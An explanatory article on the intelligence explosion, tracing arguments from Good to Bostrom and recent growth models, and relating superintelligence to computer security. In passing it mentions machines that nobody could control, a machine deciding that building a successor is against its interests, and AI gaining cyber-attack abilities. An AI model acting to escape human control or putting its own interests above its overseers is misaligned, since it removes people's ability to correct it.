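# The intelligence explosion: how AI might improve itself to superintelligence, and what that would mean for computer security

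## What an intelligence explosion is and why computer security comes into it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed up the research further. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. The process might end in superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

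AI companies now use AI to build AI. The *Technical primer* (November 2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) write and run code at these companies, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Some observers see this as the start of Good's loop. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that others see it as no more remarkable than the move from paper to spreadsheets.

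An intelligence explosion would affect computer security because a more capable AI would be better at breaking into computers and at keeping others out. AISI warns that faster AI research could produce the abilities needed for cyber attacks before anyone has measured them or tested safeguards. The same abilities could help the people who repair computer systems.

### What the terms mean

A superintelligence must have broad abilities. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it is not a superintelligence because it can do nothing else. Good compared his machine with any single person, however clever, and the argument about security needs no higher standard than that. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long study from Google DeepMind, sets a much higher one. Its superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who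 spend ten years on one problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The humans are allowed only the technology of 2010, since otherwise they could win by building a superintelligence first.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build even better ones, with or without human help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, rather than the lone program rewriting its own code that the phrase suggests. The loop is recursive because the gains of each round add to the capacity for the next.

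Writers define recursive self-improvement differently, so two people can agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether it has begun there. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers use the term for any feedback from a model to its successors, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. (Exponential growth means growth by the same percentage every year.) Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says that the company has not reached that point. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires each system to help produce a successor that makes the next improvement with fewer resources, or a bigger one with the same resources, and requires this to continue over a series of systems.

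Researchers define "intelligence explosion" in different ways. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI capability going to infinity in finite time, which can happen in certain equations but not in a physical process. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and colleagues, September 2026) uses the term for years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Between these, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) draws attention to growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at any finite date. An objection that rules out infinite growth may therefore not rule out GovAI's version. The broader idea, a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI capability grow at an increasing rate, is the one that matters for security.

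Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up through its own feedback, with no growth in human labour or computing power. They distinguish this from full automation, though people often equate the two. A company could hand every research job to AI and still see progress slow down if each new idea were harder to find than the last.

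### How an AI model gets better

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge quantity of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers through training, an automated process that shows the network enormous amounts of data and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. A developer who wants a better model can work on the algorithms, the data or the computing power, known as compute.

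Algorithms include the structure of the network, the training procedure and the techniques for getting good work out of the finished model. Progress in algorithms is measured by algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms had by 2026 cut the computation needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a leading language model in 2019, by a factor of 700. Genewein and colleagues note that most such gains come from many small changes that add up, with only occasional breakthroughs. This makes the work more promising to automate, since small changes are easier to propose and test in bulk.

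Data used to be mostly text that people wrote. It now also includes material that AI systems generate and records of their attempts at tasks, with scores for how well they did.

AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute is used to build the model. Experimental compute is used to test ideas, mostly in trial runs whose results customers never see. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, whether it is answering the public or working as a researcher inside the company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs.

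Genewein and colleagues roughly estimate that each year chips give about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, developers spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. These factors multiply to a little over eleven, which they round down to ten. On that estimate, developers can do each year what would have taken ten times their computing power the year before.

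An AI that does AI research could improve some of these inputs directly by devising better algorithms, producing and filtering data, and choosing experiments that yield more information for the same compute. It could not directly increase the number of chips, which depends on factories, but more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it. GovAI points out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and that copies running in parallel could add the equivalent of millions.

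### Three feedback loops

AI could help improve AI through better software, chip design or chip manufacturing, and each of these creates a feedback loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the loops mainly by how long each takes to complete a cycle.

| Loop | What AI would do | What holds up each turn | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, data and ways of using a model | Training a new leading model | About 3 months |
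| Chip design | Do the research and design work of the chip industry | Fitting new technology into factories and producing a new stock of chips | Many months |
| Chip production | Direct robots that build and run chip factories | Building the factories | Years |

The generation time is the time it takes to get from an AI system to the improved system it helps to make. Some software improvements, such as extra training on top of an existing model, already take much less than three months, and AI might shorten the other delays too. In Ord's analysis, growth can run to infinity only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

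Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect the training data they need by watching their own staff do it. Chip design depends more on specialist knowledge learned through apprenticeship at other companies, and its experiments are physical. Chip production needs capable robots. If the feedback loop in software were enough on its own, with the stock of chips held fixed, it would produce a software intelligence explosion, the kind with the greatest potential to be sudden. If it were too weak, the slower feedback loops in chip design and production could still add to it later.

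In another feedback loop, better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which are used to train better AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly under way within individual companies, but they expect the wider economic loops to run more slowly than the one through algorithms.

### Flaws in computer systems

Suppose a public library lets readers renew books on its website by typing in a number of weeks. The programmer expected one, two or three, and didn't make the program reject larger numbers. A reader could type 5,000 and renew a book for about ninety-six years.

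The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend. Typing 5,000 is an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. The reader is the attacker. The defender is whoever looks after the website, spots the missing check and adds it, a repair programmers call a patch. Real systems run to millions of lines of code and their flaws are far harder to see, but attacker and defender both still start by working out what a program will do in circumstances its author never considered, so an AI that becomes very good at this becomes useful to both.

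### The argument in steps

The case that an intelligence explosion would put AI above human experts in security runs as follows.

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Better AI systems do it better.
3. The gains outpace the rising difficulty of finding further gains, so progress speeds up.
4. The process carries AI past the best humans by a wide margin before it levels off.
5. Finding and fixing flaws in computer systems is intellectual work.
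6. AI therefore surpasses human experts at finding and fixing them.

Most of the dispute is about steps 3, 4 and 6. The first claim is already partly true, though nobody has shown that AI can do all of AI research. The claim that security is intellectual work is hard to deny.

Step 3 is disputed. Good wrote as though a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, because ideas can become harder to find or some necessary input can run short. The outcome depends on how much the software improves when total research effort doubles. If its quality more than doubles, each doubling arrives sooner than the one before. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, illustrate this pattern with the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double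 from 200 million but only 40 to double from 3.2 billion. A larger population had more farmers and also more people thinking about how to farm. However, *From Grind to Grasp* cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of products and firms.

AI progress could accelerate and still level off before superintelligence. Davidson and colleagues treat every such acceleration as one stretch of an S-shaped curve, which steepens and then flattens as the system nears some limit. Step 4 requires the curve to flatten well above human level, and no one yet knows where it would flatten. AI might also improve faster at some kinds of work than at others. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could plausibly advance quickly on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as much of programming and mathematics, and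 more slowly on the rest. That would fall short of superintelligence, but AI might still advance quickly on much of security work, because so much of it is work on code.

Step 6 is plausible, because AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work would presumably exceed them at computer security too. But it isn't certain, because "nearly all" leaves room for exceptions, and a security expert's results also depend on things other than thinking, such as access to the system and how long organisations take to install a patch. Even an AI that surpassed every human expert would not necessarily be able to break into every system. Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would still face limits from physics and from the large amount of computation that some problems require.

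The conclusion about security could hold even if step 3 fails. AI that improves at a steady or slowing pace can still overtake human experts at a particular kind of work. AISI reported in 2026 that the length of the tasks leading models could complete alone, in a narrow set of its security tests, had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. Human researchers drove most of that improvement. According to company figures quoted by GovAI, as late as spring 2026 AI was completing only about 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with no more than high-level supervision. By August the share was 26%. If the feedback loop proves weak, more chips and human ideas could still make AI better than the experts, but defenders would have more time to prepare.

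## The original argument, from Good to Bostrom

In December 1958 I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave a lecture at IBM on whether engineers could build a thinking machine by imitating the brain's nerve cells. He ended the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), by considering what would happen if they succeeded. Once they had built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, its owners could have it design a better one, and at that point an "explosion" would "clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. Good thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

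Good expected the change to be quick. He thought an artificial brain would probably be of little use until it was close to a critical size, so there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Good (1965) made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine, his term for a superintelligence, as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first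 such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

People who quote the passage usually leave out that last condition, as the technology website Gizmodo has noted. The condition affects only whether people would benefit, since a machine that nobody could control might design its successors just as well.

Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be a poor bargain, but thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent. He gave no reason for this estimate, and Bowden might have been right if going far beyond human intelligence were very expensive.

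### Forecasts

In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take between 13 and 30 years. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century, but nobody did.

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University, centred his argument on a forecast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. It would then drive progress, and he saw no reason why that progress should not include creating still more intelligent beings, each in less time than the last. He called the event the Singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would no longer work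 beyond it.

Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he described how he might be wrong. If single nerve cells compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, when design work became too complex to automate. Hardware progress has not levelled off, but faster hardware does not guarantee better AI. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers thought that software was the bigger obstacle and that hardware trends were a poor guide to dates. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it by 2100 at over one half.

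Faster hardware could also produce a runaway. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and AI systems running on those computers then take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the endless series of doublings fits into four years. Chalmers traces this argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and treats it as separate from Good's because the designers become faster without becoming smarter. Vinge doubted that speed could replace intelligence. He asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

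### How much better each machine must be

Chalmers restates Good's inference as follows. If a machine is better than people at designing machines, the best machine it can design is better than the best that people can design. People designed this machine, so it is no better than the best they can design, and it can therefore design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to that successor and to the one after it.

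The first step has a gap. "People" here has to mean everyone who worked on the machine, but Good's definition compares the machine with only one person at a time. A machine might be a better designer than any individual but a worse one than the company that built it, which has thousands of staff and decades of other people's research to draw on. Running many copies of the machine might make up the difference, depending on what each copy costs and how well the copies work together.

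The larger gap in the argument is that each machine can be better than the last without an explosion. Suppose every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before. After fifty generations, the machines are over a hundred times as intelligent as at the start. Now suppose the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original.

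Good therefore also had to assume that a machine better at design produces a successor that is improved enough to keep the process going. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He uses it in an argument with three premises.

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
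2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence, which he takes to be as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, and he allows centuries for the first premise. He supports that premise by pointing out that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. For the second premise, he argues that AI will probably come from a method that developers can keep improving, such as machine learning. Biological reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children.

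The third premise contains Good's loop, and Chalmers defends it by mathematical induction, which means showing that a first case holds and that each case leads to the next. He defines his terms so that most of the steps are true automatically, and the rest of the defense depends almost entirely on the proportionality thesis. The thesis has to hold only for some type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

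Chalmers observes in its favour that small differences in design ability among humans seem to make large differences to what they design. For example, Turing helped to produce the computer, while an average person would have produced nothing important. This is some reason to expect a large first gain from a machine cleverer than Turing, but a weaker reason to expect equally large gains twenty generations later, when the machines have already made the easier discoveries.

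### Returns on reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recast the missing premise as a question about investment. A system can use its thinking to obtain more computers, faster ones or better algorithms, all of which increase the amount of thinking it can do. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this gain "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

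He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that the physicist Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, a number called *k*, and dies away if *k* is below 1. In Fermi's pile *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. Had *k* been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop thus depends on both how much each round returns and how long each round takes, which for AI is the generation time.

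Yudkowsky does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. He uses *k* to sort three positions.

- **Below 1.** Each further gain costs far more than the one before. If a million units of work buy six units of improvement, and the relation is logarithmic, then reinvesting those six units raises the yield only to about 6.000003. The process fizzles out.
- **Slightly above 1.** AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and grows by a few per cent a year. Growth speeds up gradually, and no single AI contributes more than a small part of it. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
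- **Far above 1, with short delays.** One system improves its own software, gains access to much more hardware, and pulls away from everyone else before anyone has built a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky argues for the third position, partly from human evolution. If better brains required exponentially more effort, evolution might have needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't take that long. He adds that farming, science and computers made humanity far more capable, but people could never use those gains to speed up their own neurons, the way an AI could speed up its hardware.

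He calls this version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified", but it is evidence against the idea that intelligence reaches a limit somewhere between apes and people. It is much weaker evidence about intelligence above the human level, where evolution has left no record. What was easy for natural selection may also be hard for engineers, and the record is biased, since only a species whose brains did improve could study it.

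Chess provides more exact evidence. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, and it needs exponentially more computing power to look steadily further ahead. Each extra step seems to add a similar amount to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Exponential growth in hardware alone therefore produces only steady improvement, which fits the first position. But Yudkowsky also notes that chess algorithms had recently been improving much faster than chess hardware.

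A steady rise in Elo may not be slow progress. A given gap between two ratings means the same chance of winning at any level, so a program whose rating rises steadily keeps multiplying its odds against a fixed opponent. Its progress is linear in rating but exponential in odds. Chalmers admits that if his own argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. For example, a rise from 10 to 100 to 1,000 on one scale is a rise from 1 to 2 to 3 on its base-10 logarithm. A claim that intelligence will "explode" therefore means little without a specified measure. Algorithmic efficiency avoids much of this problem because researchers can count computations.

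### Design effort and difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from a machine that matched an ordinary person to one far beyond all of humanity combined. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calls this transition the takeoff. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He wrote its speed as a fraction:

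speed of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. It includes the work of the system itself, of the project that owns it, and of everyone else whose research the project can use. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When it is high, a lot of work produces a small gain. It can rise as designers use up the easy ideas, or fall when one discovery makes others easier. Bostrom compares it to a jigsaw, where the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again.

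The crossover is the point at which the system does more of the work of improving itself than everyone else combined. From then on, any improvement in the system also increases the effort that goes into improving it.

In Bostrom's example, people put a constant effort into a system before the crossover, and its capability doubles every 18 months. Since constant effort produces ever larger gains, recalcitrance must be falling, and it halves whenever capability doubles. Suppose recalcitrance keeps falling this way, people keep up their effort, and the system adds its own effort in proportion to its capability. The speed of improvement is then (*c* + *I*) × *I*, where *c* is the people's effort and *I* is the system's capability. The two efforts are equal at the crossover, and capability then rises as follows.

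| Capability, as a multiple of its level at the crossover | Months after the crossover |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 14.9 |
| 16 | 16.4 |
| 1,000 | just under 18 |

At exactly 18 months the equation gives infinity. Bostrom expects physical limits to intervene before that, and offers the example only as an illustration.

The equation allows either an explosion or slow growth, depending heavily on how recalcitrance changes. In the simpler case where the system does all the work on itself, the time it needs to double its capability is proportional to recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, so does the doubling time, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance doubles whenever capability does, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and capability grows linearly.

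The example also assumes that human effort stayed constant while capability doubled every 18 months. Bostrom says this rate roughly matches the history of computer chips and software, but research effort was probably rising over that period, in line with the findings of Bloom and colleagues. If effort had doubled along with capability, the same doubling rate would imply constant recalcitrance, and the curve would never reach infinity.

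Bostrom had other reasons to think recalcitrance might be low near human level. Developers might be missing a single insight, and finding it could take the system from below human level to far above it in one jump. An AI that reached human level before it had read much could then read through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. And if the finished program needed little computing power, its owners could immediately run vast numbers of copies.

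The argument from reading is weaker now, because language models take in much of the world's text early in their training and so have already had most of that gain. The argument from copies has held up better. Bostrom recognised that the first human-level machine might come from a large project using supercomputers that would be expensive to expand, and today's leading models do need very large data centres. But the chips that train a model can afterwards run many copies of it. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but did not rule out a slow one. Testing that conclusion would require measuring the quantities in his equation, and in 2014 he had no measurement of recalcitrance for AI research.

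### What follows by definition

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, an intelligence explosion might not happen. Chalmers sorts the obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles concern the loop itself. Intelligence may have an upper limit close to the human level, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish, which he considers the most serious of these obstacles. Correlation obstacles arise if other important abilities do not improve along with the one that grows. Manifestation obstacles arise when people or machines could continue the process but don't, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, a law, or a lack of motivation.

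Chalmers calls the obstacles in this last group defeaters, and he concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters". He avoids defining a defeater as anything that prevents superintelligence, because that would make his conclusion true whatever happened. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People might forbid the work, or a machine might see that creating a successor was against its interests.

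Adding the missing premises makes the argument valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Whether the premises are true is mostly an empirical question.

| Claim | What decides it |
|---|---|
| A machine that surpasses every person at all intellectual work surpasses every person at designing AI | The definition |
| It also surpasses the organisation that built it | Evidence about teams, copies and costs |
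| Each successor is better by enough for the process to continue | Evidence about returns to research |
| Enough such gains add up to superintelligence | The scale, and where the limits lie |
| People and machines go on building successors | Choices, laws, resources and accidents |
| A machine that surpasses every person at all intellectual work surpasses every person at finding flaws in computer systems | The definition |

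Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity and finding flaws in programs is another, so an ultraintelligent machine would be the best security expert in the world, just as it would be the best machine designer. But this follows from the definition alone, which doesn't show that such a machine will ever exist. If returns to research diminish quickly, no one will ever build one.

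Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need such a demanding definition, or any general notion of intelligence. It also works if a system can use some narrower ability, such as programming, to increase that same ability, and if its other abilities rise along with it. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, still treats general intelligence as the quantity that is supposed to grow.

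A loop that improved only programming would have less to achieve than Good's, since it would not have to make AI better than humans at everything. But skill in security would no longer follow from the definition, so someone would have to show that AI systems that get better at writing programs also get better at finding flaws in them. That is plausible, because both require working out what a program will do, and researchers can test it on existing systems.

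## The case for a software explosion, and how fast it could run

Researchers who now argue for an intelligence explosion rely less on the idea of general intelligence than Good did. They ask how much computation an AI needs to do a given amount of research, and what would happen if AI systems kept reducing the computation needed. They usually assume a fixed stock of chips, so every gain has to come from better software. Their equations come from economists, who have spent decades studying how research effort turns into progress.

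### The growth equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress. Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. People who work at the same time may chase the same idea or have to wait for one another, so λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate falls by about 30% every time the technology doubles, unless more researchers join. A fixed number of researchers would therefore take longer to achieve each doubling than the last. Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially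 because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown exponentially.

Now let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of research labour then depends on how much compute there is, C, and how efficiently the software uses it:

L = C × A

If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

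dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, every doubling of efficiency also doubles the effort. If that doubling of effort produces more than one further doubling of efficiency, the loop accelerates, so the threshold is r = 1. Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, which passes 1 in exactly the same cases, but the numbers differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

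Suppose the first doubling takes six months and λ is 0.6. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 5.6 months | 6.7 months |
| 6th | 4.2 months | 10 months |
| 11th | 3 months | 17 months |
| 21st | 1.5 months | 4 years |

Eleven doublings make the software about two thousand times as efficient. That takes four years if β is 0.5 and nearly ten if it is 0.75. In the faster case, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives infinite efficiency after about seven and a half years. The second doubling differs by only about a month between the two cases, so an observer with rough measurements could easily mistake one for the other.

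### A loop that runs on software alone

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation. They start from the day when AI can do every task in AI research.

Eth and Davidson expect the research workforce to become much larger at that point, because training a leading model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. In 2025, the chips that had trained such a model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first fully capable systems might be slow. If they needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson reply that better software would soon reduce this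 time. They estimated that software efficiency was already doubling about every six months, and guessed that automation might shorten this to a month or two.

Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on r, and they explain why with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress fizzles out because each doubling takes longer than the last.

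Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last. Two researchers finish the three papers in six weeks, and four researchers finish the next batch in about five. The whole series of doublings takes eight months. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion only if each doubling takes at least twice as much work as the one before.

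Software progress could be fast at first even if it later fizzles. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about thirty times better in a little under a year, which they very roughly compare with the recent yearly growth of AI capacity from chips and software together. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

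They estimated from the record of AI and other software that r was about 1 to 4. They lowered this to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year. That range lies on both sides of the threshold, and they concluded only that a software intelligence explosion was "at least decently likely".

Eth and Davidson also considered training time. Training a leading system can take months, so if every round of improvement needs a new training run, doublings cannot keep happening every few days. They argue that a company could use part of each gain to shorten training. If algorithms became thirty times as efficient, it could cut the length of a run to a third and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. It could also improve existing models without starting again, by giving them better tools or short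 bursts of extra training. They therefore expect retraining to delay an explosion but not prevent it. However, this works only as long as training runs can keep getting shorter.

Davidson and colleagues estimate a chance of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. They put the figure at about 65% for the chip design loop and about 80% for the chip production loop, which is the slowest of the three. The loops may also strengthen one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field of research help other fields, and growth pays for more research. In its simple simulation, growth reached infinity within six years when AI took over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

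### How much progress in a year

If r is above 1, progress speeds up, but the acceleration could be too gradual for anyone to notice, or it could stop after a few doublings. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate how much progress would happen in a short period.

They imagine a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The company gets no more chips, and it never pauses to let people check the work or catch up.

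Davidson and Houlden also add experiments to the growth equation. They model research as a combination of thinking and compute, L^α × C^(1−α), where α (alpha) is the share that depends on thinking. Since C is fixed, r becomes λα/β. The example with six-month doublings set α to 1, which assumes that research needs only thinking. Their middle estimates are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which again give an r of 1.2.

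They then ran many simulations, each time drawing values at random from ranges they considered plausible. These were the most important.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 10^6 times | 10^11 times | 10^16 times |

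Nine hundred times the labour speeds up progress by much less than 900 times, because the AI researchers duplicate one another's work and share the same chips for their experiments. With the middle values of α and λ, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast. Having them think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast, since faster thinking adds no duplication. Together these give a factor of about 15. A survey of five AI researchers implied a factor of 10 or 28, depending on how the interviewer put the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have found some of the easier improvements.

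Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more efficient AI training could become by comparing it with human learning. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations during thirty years of learning. They suppose that the first AI able to automate research takes about 10^28 operations to train, so its training could become roughly ten thousand times as efficient before it matched a person's. Training could also become more efficient than human learning, because an AI could learn from much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, use learning rules that biological neurons cannot carry out, and pass what it knows directly to its copies. They guess that these gains would multiply efficiency by another ten thousand to ten billion, and call this a "massive remaining uncertainty".

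Software cannot keep improving forever on the same chips, so r must eventually drop below 1, as GovAI also points out. In the simulations, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that r could actually decline much earlier or much later.

They measure the results in years of AI progress at recent rates, counting gains from both chips and software. They put the chance that a software explosion would produce at least three years of progress within one year at about 60%, and within four months at about 40%. The chance of ten years of progress was about 20% within one year and 10% within four months. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

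They also use an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe what six years of progress might mean. A company might begin with 30,000 AI systems, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast. It might end with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as that expert. The gap in ability between each of these systems and a top expert would be about three times the gap between a top expert and an ordinary one. The systems would probably count as superintelligent, at least in AI research.

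The 60% figure depends more on the initial speed-up than on the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software that improves eight times as fast produces four years of overall progress in a year, even if it never accelerates again. At their median values, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and this small gain disappears as r falls. Three years of progress in one therefore requires only a large initial speed-up that does not fade too quickly, not an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Fitting ten years of progress into one is harder. Davidson and Houlden think progress could accelerate for long enough if software has room to improve more than ten-billion-fold and r stays high until software is close to its limit, a combination they consider plausible but unlikely.

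They tried two changes to the model. Allowing for the time needed to retrain models made little difference. Letting AI take over the research gradually raised the chance of ten years of AI progress in one year from about 20% to about 30%, though that simulation started earlier, with higher values for r and for the room left to improve. They call the exercise a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact numbers. They conclude more broadly that AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year, and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times without a fundamentally new approach to AI. That is much slower than the explosion over days or weeks that Bostrom thought possible.

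### More researchers or better ones

Ord argues that these equations describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. The variable A measures efficiency, so when it doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, but none of them is any cleverer than before. He regards this as something of a lower bound on what might happen, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, but he points out that the intelligence explosion itself still has to be modelled.

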